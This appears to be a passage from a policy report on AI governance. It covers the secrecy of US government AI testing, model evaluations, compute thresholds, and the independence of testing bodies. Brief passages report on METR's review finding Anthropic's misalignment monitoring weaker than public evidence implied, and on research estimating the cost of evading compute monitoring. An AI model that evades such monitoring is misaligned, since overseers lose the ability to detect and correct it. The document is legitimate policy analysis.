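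The order did not require CAISI to stop publishing. Agencies were to share the classified assessments, which covered only cyber capabilities, with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted that few people would object to the order's cyber defence measures in isolation.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had separately told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could continue testing for the government. Gizmodo named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. It also reported that some officials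 thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

The pause could have resulted from security fears, a struggle over who should do the testing, or both. The struggle would be a motive of political convenience, and it would explain why the instruction covered CAISI's reports in general while the order classified only cyber testing.

### The letters from Congress

Republicans and Democrats both objected. In a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and the aim of protecting important computer systems. But he argued that publishing results helped other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

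Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous because it mentions both the sharing of assessments and the threshold for a covered model just before it says that the director will make "such a determination." The phrase more naturally refers to the threshold. If so, the order doesn't specify who settles a disagreement about sharing, and a researcher who wanted a result released would not know whom to ask.

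The second letter, published on 13 August, came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why CAISI had removed information about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked its reports, and he requested an answer by 1 September.

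Khanna also complained, citing press reports, that CAISI had left findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models out of its latest evaluations. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to test for both and to publish the results where appropriate. State secrecy can't easily explain the omission, because anyone can ask an open Chinese model about Tiananmen Square and read the answer. CAISI may have suppressed the findings, or its small team may simply have dropped the test.

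### What CAISI still published

Either the halt was never complete or it soon eased. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released the main findings of its assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. The full version, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), is 21 pages long and dated 8 July. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had similar cyber abilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison.

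The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so the assessment gave defenders a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

The two institutes tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious result, running any code on the target. The most capable models in the comparison did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

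An attacker could use some of this information to choose a model, so the report is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The two governments published it anyway, presumably because companies needed to know what the model could do. This was sensible because attackers could soon test the model themselves.

The report's text doesn't name the leading American models, and it gives most of their results as averages. An average of 20 tasks could mean that two models each completed 20, or that one completed 35 and the other five. The text gives separate results for the closed models that were best at the network attack, but doesn't identify them. These models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. A customer choosing between the American models would learn little from the report. But CAISI did name American models in the GLM-5.2 assessment, so the halt didn't cover every comparison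 with them.

CAISI and its successor, CAISSI, continued to publish in the autumn. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and the October guidance on AI incidents. On 28 October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. The centre published its draft on uplift studies on 24 November.

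The Associated Press was therefore wrong, or at least too sweeping, when it reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The restriction seems to have persisted for assessments of the newest American models, and perhaps for findings on Chinese propaganda. The centre appears to have published few full assessments of American models since 2024, so the public lost less than the reports implied. But the pause was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the order. They finished the framework at the end of July, yet the centre's later announcements still concern Chinese models, testing methods and incident guidance.

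### The framework nobody outside could read

The administration also kept the framework private. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. White House staff discussed the framework with industry that day. It was unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners, which mattered to AISI because its early access depended partly on American policy. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

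Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. It adds that the administration had already retaliated against AI companies for limiting how their technology could be used. If the rules are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials apply them more harshly to a company they dislike.

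The first response was quick but nearly useless. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages of records with almost everything of interest blacked out. The records showed little more than that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that in September Protect Democracy and the government agreed on a narrower request. It covered the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported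 that the government refused despite the September agreement.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Presidential communications, deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the cybersecurity law; confidential commercial information |

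The claim about commercial information is probably the strongest, because the lists of partners came from the companies' confidential customer lists. The claim about the framework is less convincing. The government said it could not separate out any part for release, but the executive order had already made public the 30-day limit and the general procedure, so it is hard to believe that all seven pages would endanger national security.

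A White House response quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* also suggested that officials would not necessarily publish material just because it was unclassified. Officials can legally withhold some unclassified material, such as legal advice, but that is a different argument from national security. Protect Democracy can ask a judge to decide, and the judge can read the disputed documents in private. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

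### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI's leader, Nate Soares, announced a policy of non-disclosure by default in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, though no government had told it to. Soares worried that a better understanding of intelligent systems could help others build more capable AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also wanted researchers to follow their ideas without first asking whether each one was safe to share, and to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders.

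This was a reasonable worry, but the policy had serious drawbacks. Few people outside MIRI could find mistakes in the work, and donors couldn't judge whether it was worth funding. When Soares wrote two years later that the programme had largely failed, outsiders had to take his word for it. Other researchers also had little chance to learn which approaches to avoid. Outside criticism might not have saved the programme, but it might have shown sooner that the approach wasn't working.

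The policy mattered less once MIRI gave up most of that research and turned to persuading governments and the public. Its governance team now publishes work that a more secretive organisation might keep private. For instance, Robi Rahman's paper on training spread over many small sites helps a potential cheat estimate the cost of avoiding monitoring, but it also shows treaty designers which loophole to close. A government that could afford the hardware could probably do the calculation itself, so publishing was the better choice.

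### How strong is the security case?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the contents of a test. If a classified exercise uses an undisclosed software flaw, publishing the flaw could expose real computers to attack. Publishing test questions also lets developers train on them, which would make later scores meaningless. Companies may also be more willing to hand over unreleased models if they trust the government to keep their secrets.

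The same arguments are much weaker for the overall scores of a model that is already on sale. UK AISI published cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, and in July it compared the cyber abilities of open and closed models. If Britain could publish such results without obvious harm, the United States probably could too. American officials might know of a danger that their British colleagues don't, but they haven't given any public reason to think so.

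Secrecy can also leave mistakes uncorrected. In the national institutes' first joint test, Singapore's team corrected its mathematics score after the teams compared their work. A single agency working in secret might have kept the wrong score. An error in the classified cyber tests could be more serious, since it might lead the NSA's director to put a model in the wrong category.

Outsiders can't correct such an error if they don't know the score, the method or the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related point that Americans should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Agencies can check each other's work in private, but they may share assumptions and superiors.

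### Delays, summaries and cleared reviewers

Delaying publication works well when the danger is temporary. If the developer of a hosted model can block a harmful phrase in two weeks, a tester can wait and then publish everything. Delay works less well for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the vulnerable version can keep using it forever. In that case, users may need an early warning, and the tester may have to leave out the phrase permanently.

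A long delay can also continue after it has stopped being useful. The open model GLM-5.2 came out only four months after Opus 4.6, which it roughly matched in cyber abilities. If CAISI had found a dangerous ability in Opus 4.6 at its launch and kept the result secret for six months, an open model of similar skill would have been available for about two months before the public heard about the danger. Tying the delay to an event, such as a fix or the release of a comparable open model, would be better, with a latest date in case neither happens.

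Summaries can keep the details of a test confidential, but they need enough numbers to be useful. Reporting that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts is more informative than the true but alarming statement that it can complete one. With so few attempts, the model's real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Publishing the number of attempts gives attackers almost no help and stops readers from treating one success as a reliable ability.

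When even a good summary would reveal too much, an outside reviewer can read the full evidence and publish a judgement. METR did this in October 2026 with its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It was much less confident in the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

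METR had also seen examples missing from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only that evidence would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if they reached the same conclusion about the overall risk. METR could correct this impression without publishing the examples.

Outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of those examples, and METR depends on companies for this kind of access. A company could invite only friendly reviewers or refuse to invite a critical one again. The arrangement would be stronger if someone other than the company chose the reviewer, and if the reviewer could always say whether the withheld evidence made the conclusion better or worse. The company could still ask for cuts to protect a trade secret, but it should not be able to remove the reviewer's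 statement about the withheld evidence.

Governments could use a similar method for classified tests. Members of Congress and staff with security clearances could read CAISI's unpublished assessments and say publicly whether the administration's account of them was fair. Khanna's questions about blocked reports would be a good place to start, because officials could answer them in a private briefing without revealing anything to attackers.

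## Which research has reached law and policy, and by what route?

Three ideas from technical AI governance research have clearly reached official rules: thresholds based on training compute, security levels for model weights, and safety policies that frontier developers write for themselves. It is harder to show who brought each idea into the rules. The EU's Code of Practice refers to RAND's security report by name. But nobody has published the drafts that RAND staff reportedly wrote for the White House, so the case for RAND's influence on the first compute threshold rests on dates, testimony and press reports.

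### How 10²⁶ got into an executive order

In March 2023, Matheny suggested to a Senate committee that the government track where powerful AI hardware goes and what people use it for, but he proposed no threshold (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

An appendix on legal definitions in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), a paper led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, gave 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as an example of a threshold above which a general-purpose model might have dangerous abilities. Anderljung and his co-authors made no firm recommendation. They liked that such a rule was simple and that a developer could apply it before training began. But they warned that better algorithms would make models below the threshold more capable each year, and suggested lowering it automatically to compensate.

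On 19 September 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed to a Senate subcommittee that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations should have to protect them from theft (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). Six weeks later, President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report on models above the same threshold. Alstott had worked on technology and national security at the White House before joining RAND.

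The order fell short of Alstott's six recommendations, although Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed in a letter that it captured them all (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Alstott wanted independent assessors to review the largest models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and he wanted unsafe models held back. The order only required companies to share the results of their red-team tests and describe how they protected the weights.

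RAND probably influenced the threshold, since it has confirmed that its staff were involved in the order. But White House officials could also have read the July paper themselves.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a month later *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) noted that no known model had passed its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore probably never applied to a finished model, though companies also had to report planned training. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, but the newer order relies on classified cyber tests instead of a compute threshold.

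### Europe picks a lower number

Compute entered the negotiations on the EU AI Act late. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the suggestion to the "Center for AI Governance", presumably GovAI, and also points to the July 2023 paper. Negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, and Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported on 7 December that they had settled on 10²⁵. Because the highest option was 100,000 times the lowest, researchers seem to have persuaded negotiators to use compute but given them little guidance on where to set the threshold.

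Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American one of 10²⁶. It would need nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that computing costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, so the computing for this model would cost roughly $25 million, excluding staff and experiments.

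California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold was criticized as both too high and too low. In December 2023 the legal scholar Hacker (2023) called it too high because he knew of only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would pass 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 81 would pass 10²⁶. The EU still had the same threshold in October 2026, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

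### Is compute too poor a proxy?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her description of fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It adds that developers can get similar abilities from less compute by reusing existing models or by training a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation).

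A model can also do more of its computing after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the threshold might match one above it by spending longer on each answer. This has limits, since a model as weak as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But MIRI's treaty proposal estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which works by reasoning at length, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than half the EU's threshold.

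Heim and Koessler, who were both at GovAI, accept much of this. More compute lowers a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually bring more abilities, and more abilities can bring more risk, but none of these links is reliable. They defend compute only as a first filter. Regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, then use tests to decide which safeguards those models need. Tests can't be the first filter because nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, which must assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users, even though a count of users doesn't measure harm either.

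This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the tests can clear them. It is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they may never be tested. The AI Act partly covers this gap by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only the main training run. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute, though they knew of a case where it added 14%. Under the AI Act's recitals, fine-tuning compute counts too. A model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its main run would cross the Act's threshold if fine-tuning added 14%, but not if it added 1%.

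Their paper came out in May 2024, after Biden's order and the political agreement on the AI Act, and described the literature on compute thresholds as scarce. Governments had adopted these thresholds before researchers had properly worked out what they were useful for.

### RAND's five security levels

The link from research to official text is clearest for RAND's work on protecting model weights. RAND issued an interim report in 2023 and the final version in 2024. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote the final version with Dan Lahav, whose security company is now called Irregular. *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and recommends defences for five security levels.

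| Level | Attackers that the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the security levels in RAND's report to describe how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. The Code of Practice asks developers to explain how far their security matches international standards or other guidance, and RAND's report is the only example it gives. Each developer sets its own security goal instead of having to meet a particular level, but the goal must include protection against at least outside criminals and insiders, roughly the attackers in SL3.

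Later work has adopted RAND's vocabulary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its name from the report and sets out requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to protect know-how, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

The report gave companies and officials short names for security levels they already needed to discuss, and the use of a name like "SL3" can be traced back to it. But a company can easily cite a level without having reached it, and outsiders would have to inspect its systems to find out.

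### From METR's proposal to state law

A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic published the first in September 2023 after working on it with METR, which published a broader proposal later that month. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR says it introduced the concept. Its work with Anthropic makes this credible, though *Frontier AI Regulation* had already proposed that developers assess dangerous abilities and use the results to guide release decisions.

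OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not yet published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The Code of Practice then turned the voluntary policy into a way of complying with the AI Act. Developers that sign the Code must write a framework that sets tiers of risk, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when their models will reach the next tier. They must send the framework to the AI Office and may release a model only if its risks are acceptable. Developers judge this themselves, as they did under the voluntary policies.

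California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, and Rishi Bommasani, who also works on the transparency index, was one of the main writers. Their final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency from developers, and Senator Scott Wiener revised SB 53 accordingly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's law will do much the same.

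Outsiders also commented on California's draft report. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that obligations would go out of date and that legislators would probably not include a way to update them. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to review the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

These laws give the public a firmer assurance than a company's promise. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has revised its policy at least eight times, reaching version 3.4 in 2026. SB 53 requires a company to have a policy, though the company can still rewrite it.

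### Academics as drafters

The European Commission had thirteen outside experts draft its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties. Nine of the experts are listed on the cover of its safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups, and the vice-chairs included Anderljung, Marta Ziosi of Oxford and Anka Reuel of Stanford. Anderljung, who had helped to suggest a compute threshold in 2023, therefore also helped to write the rules for models above such a threshold.

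The drafters had less power than this suggests, because they could not change the AI Act itself. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover many more and asked the Commission to raise it or find another solution, but the threshold was unchanged more than a year later.

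### Comparing the routes

| Route | Example | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that officials ask for | RAND and Biden's order; California's expert report | Six weeks from Alstott's testimony to the order; about three months from California's report to its law | Officials can ignore the advice, and their successors can reverse it |
| People moving into office | CSET staff in the Biden White House | Hard to date | Leaves few public records |
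| Formal consultation | The Code of Practice | About nine months of drafting | Many contributors, so little clear credit |
| Developers adopt an idea first | Frontier safety policies | Nearly two years from Anthropic's policy to the Code | Companies choose what they can live with |

Records of people moving into office sometimes emerge years later. Released documents cited in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny, while at the White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the centre Matheny had founded. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan became a leading figure in the restrictions on chip exports to China. The newspaper acknowledges that his ties to CSET don't prove that the centre or its donors dictated his views. Matheny may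 simply have hired someone who already agreed with him.

Biden's order was the quickest result but lasted less than fifteen months. The slower route through developers has produced rules in Europe and two American states, probably in part because large companies had already done much of what the rules required and so had less reason to oppose them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the Code with existing company commitments, measure by measure.

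A law based on company practice can inherit that practice's faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that many company frameworks did not explicitly connect a model's abilities to the harm they might cause. A developer can meet its own threshold without showing that the threshold is set at the right level.

Policy can also influence research. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the Code of Practice. METR helped start the practice that the Code made official, and now uses the Code to advise companies.

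### Who deserves the credit?

Several groups usually propose the same thing at about the same time, but they are often not independent. Alstott, who took the 10²⁶ figure to the Senate, also co-wrote RAND's report on model weights. Nevo and colleagues thank Lennart Heim for his help with that report, and Heim co-wrote GovAI's main defence of compute thresholds. Treating each organisation's publications as a separate source of pressure on officials would therefore count some people twice.

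People who describe research's influence on law and policy often have a reason to exaggerate it, because research groups want to impress donors and companies want customers. *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, by the security company HackerOne, says the final Code reflects many of the company's recommendations, such as red-teaming, but many others had recommended red-teaming too. Cruz had the opposite motive, to show that outsiders had captured the order, but he also gave RAND more credit than the text supports.

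Failures are harder to find because few organisations publicise advice that officials ignored. Suppose one think tank makes 40 recommendations and another makes five, and governments adopt four from each. Each might list four successes on its website, although the first failed nine times out of ten. Even the successes may be weak evidence of influence. If ten groups asked for the same reporting rule, each can truthfully say that its recommendation became law, though the rule might have passed without any one of them.

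### Licensing, a proposal that failed

Licensing had all the advantages of the compute threshold but was not adopted. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed requiring developers to get a licence to release the most capable models, and possibly to train them. Under Alstott's more detailed plan, assessors would examine the risks before training, test the model at intervals during training, and fully review its safety before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still argued that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems.

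Neither the United States nor the EU has passed an AI licensing law. Trump's 2026 order, as printed in the Federal Register, states that it does not create any compulsory licence. China's registration of chatbots comes closer to licensing.

Anderljung and his co-authors had themselves listed the objections to licensing. Licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them, and a government could abuse its right to refuse one. Licensing also posed a technical problem, because the authority has to decide that a model is safe enough to release, a judgement that even AISI declined to make in 2024.

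Alstott presented both the reporting threshold and the mandatory safety reviews to senators at the same hearing, six weeks before the order, so access to officials can't explain why the order included only the threshold. The reporting rule required some paperwork from companies but let them decide whether to release a model, whereas mandatory reviews could have delayed or stopped their most valuable products.

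## Should such research sit close to decision-makers or at a distance?

Research on governing AI is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it and they believe it. Working close to government usually helps the research reach them but can make it less credible. An institution can also be independent in some ways and not in others. A nonprofit can choose its own leader and still need a company's permission to test a model, while a ministry could let its own researchers publish freely. The American bills of 2026 would change only some of these arrangements.

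### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific advice reached decision-makers in fields such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. They concluded that advice must be sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate to have an effect. Advice is salient if it bears on a decision someone faces and arrives in time, credible if the people using it think it is technically sound, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of different interests. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) makes the same argument.

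Good research can be useless if it falls short on just one quality. For example, the Global Biodiversity Assessment had little influence because its intended readers, the countries in the UN biodiversity treaty, weren't interested in its questions. Improving one quality can also damage another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more salient, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped them.

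That suspicion is especially hard to remove in AI testing. Cash and colleagues point out that people who can't check a result themselves judge it by who produced it and how. A farmer can eventually see whether a drought forecast was right, but someone told that a secret test found a model safe can't repeat the test, and the absence of a rare disaster so far proves little. The tester's reputation therefore matters more when the results are secret.

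### The case for closeness

Government researchers can get answers to officials while there is still time to use them. AISI tests some models before launch, and the Prime Minister read its directors' warning to a parliamentary committee a day after they sent it. Officials with security clearances can combine test results with intelligence about likely attackers. A regulator such as the AI Office can order a company to cooperate.

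A research body can belong to the department that makes a decision and still have little influence on it. In 2026 the American government used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, and CAISI, part of that department, seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. Yet Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on the outcome, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

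AISI had no more legal power than CAISI but appears to have had more influence. It worked with other agencies, and one of its leaders also advised the Prime Minister. Such personal contact may matter more than an institute's formal place in government, although it is easier to lose.

### The case for distance

Outside researchers can report bad news that a government might prefer to keep quiet. METR didn't need a minister's approval to call Anthropic's risk report inadequate. CAISI's researchers had less freedom, since administration officials could reportedly order a halt to their public reports.

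Distance can also make favorable findings more believable. A comparison of American and Chinese models would be easier to trust if it came from a tester that, unlike CAISI, had no duty to promote American AI.

Outside bodies are also less exposed to elections. The American centre survived a change of president, but with a new name and a different purpose. AISI, though, survived a change of governing party in 2024 without any statute to protect it. Nonprofits can also still lose their main donor.

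Government bodies don't have to be secretive. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News compares AI testing with American car safety, where researchers at a federal agency crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. They can do this partly because crash-test results don't show anyone how to carry out an attack. But the example suggests that a government can publish unwelcome findings about an important industry if it treats publication as part of the job.

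### Five choices that make up independence

The table compares four bodies with METR, which stands for the donor-funded nonprofit. The column on model access concerns models that developers haven't released.

| Body | Who appoints and dismisses the head? | Who sets the budget, and for how long? | Who approves publication? | Who controls access to models? | Are its duties in statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
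| AISI | Its ministry, under civil service rules | The government, in multi-year plans that ministers can revise | AISI and its ministry | Developers; a White House request interrupted access for 17 days | No |
| CAISSI | The Commerce Department; the White House reportedly forced out one director | Congress, year by year | NIST and the Commerce Department; other officials reportedly halted some reports | Developers | No |
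| AI Office and scientific panel | The European Commission, which also appoints the panel's chair | EU institutions, within a seven-year plan | The Commission, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules | The Commission can demand it; the panel must go through the Office | Yes |
| RAND | Its own board | Clients and donors, for the length of a contract or grant | RAND; also the client for some government work | Developers | No, for its AI centre |
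| METR | Its own board | Donors, for the length of a grant | METR; OpenAI also had to approve the GPT-5 report | Developers | No |

METR is free of government control on all five counts, but it depends on developers for access to their models and once needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The AI Office, by contrast, has a secure legal position and can demand that access, but the Commission controls its leadership and what it releases. RAND chooses its own chief executive, yet the dispute over Open Philanthropy's grants showed how donors could influence which subjects it studied.

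A ministry could keep its testers in-house, where they can advise officials quickly, but appoint their head for a fixed term and allow dismissal only for serious misconduct. It could also require the testers to publish a summary of every test within, say, 90 days of a model's release, unless a named official gave a reason for delay. Those two rules would have made it harder to remove Collin Burns within days or to stop CAISI's reports, but they would not have made developers hand over their models.

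### Would a statute protect the American centre?

The most advanced proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsors introduced it on 18 June and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from AIP, a physics organisation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous.

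The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice the centre's current appropriation, but less than the administration requested for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule on spending limits. The centre might not receive even $20 million, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress must still provide the money.

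A similar Senate bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, has made less progress. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 26 February, and the U.S. Senate (2026) referred it to the Commerce Committee.

Supporters argue that a statute would make the centre harder to abolish and help it recruit. They are probably right, since a scientist might hesitate to join an office that a minister can close. But a statute provides only the protections written into it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that under the Senate bill the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. Unless Congress also limited dismissal, a Secretary could quickly remove a director who fell out of favour with the administration.

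A similar problem would affect publication. A legal duty to evaluate models would give the testers work, but they could still keep every result secret. A duty to report to Congress would be more useful, with a classified annex for details that could help attackers.

### An agency at arm's length

The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another office in the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer.

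One reason to move the centre is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security, but any other department would have its own interests too. The military, for example, is a customer for AI. A separate agency would avoid some of these conflicts, but it would lose easy access to NIST's measurement scientists and need its own lawyers, recruiters and security staff, which would be a heavy burden for such a small centre.

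A more independent agency might also have less influence. CAISI struggled to be heard even inside the department that formally decided what to do about Mythos. If it moved further away, officials could ignore it even more easily, unless the law required them to consult it before restricting a model. The informal reporting line to the White House brings the centre closer to decisions but gives its staff no protection from the people who make them.

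### Should AISI have legal powers?

Britain could make AISI less dependent on developers by giving it the right to demand models before release. In May 2026, an MP asked a minister whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough. According to Westminster Brief, the minister cited rules that already apply when people use AI and new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Those measures cover products in use and would not let AISI inspect an unreleased model.

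Developers now give AISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards. If AISI had legal powers, developers might be less open, because it could use its test results to punish them. Like the AI Office, AISI would need evidence that could survive a legal challenge, which could slow its tests.

A British law would not have solved the problem in September either, when the White House asked American companies to withhold their models. A company given conflicting instructions by two governments might launch later in Britain. Parliament could threaten to keep the product off the British market, but the threat would be weak if British businesses badly wanted the product and the company earned most of its money elsewhere.

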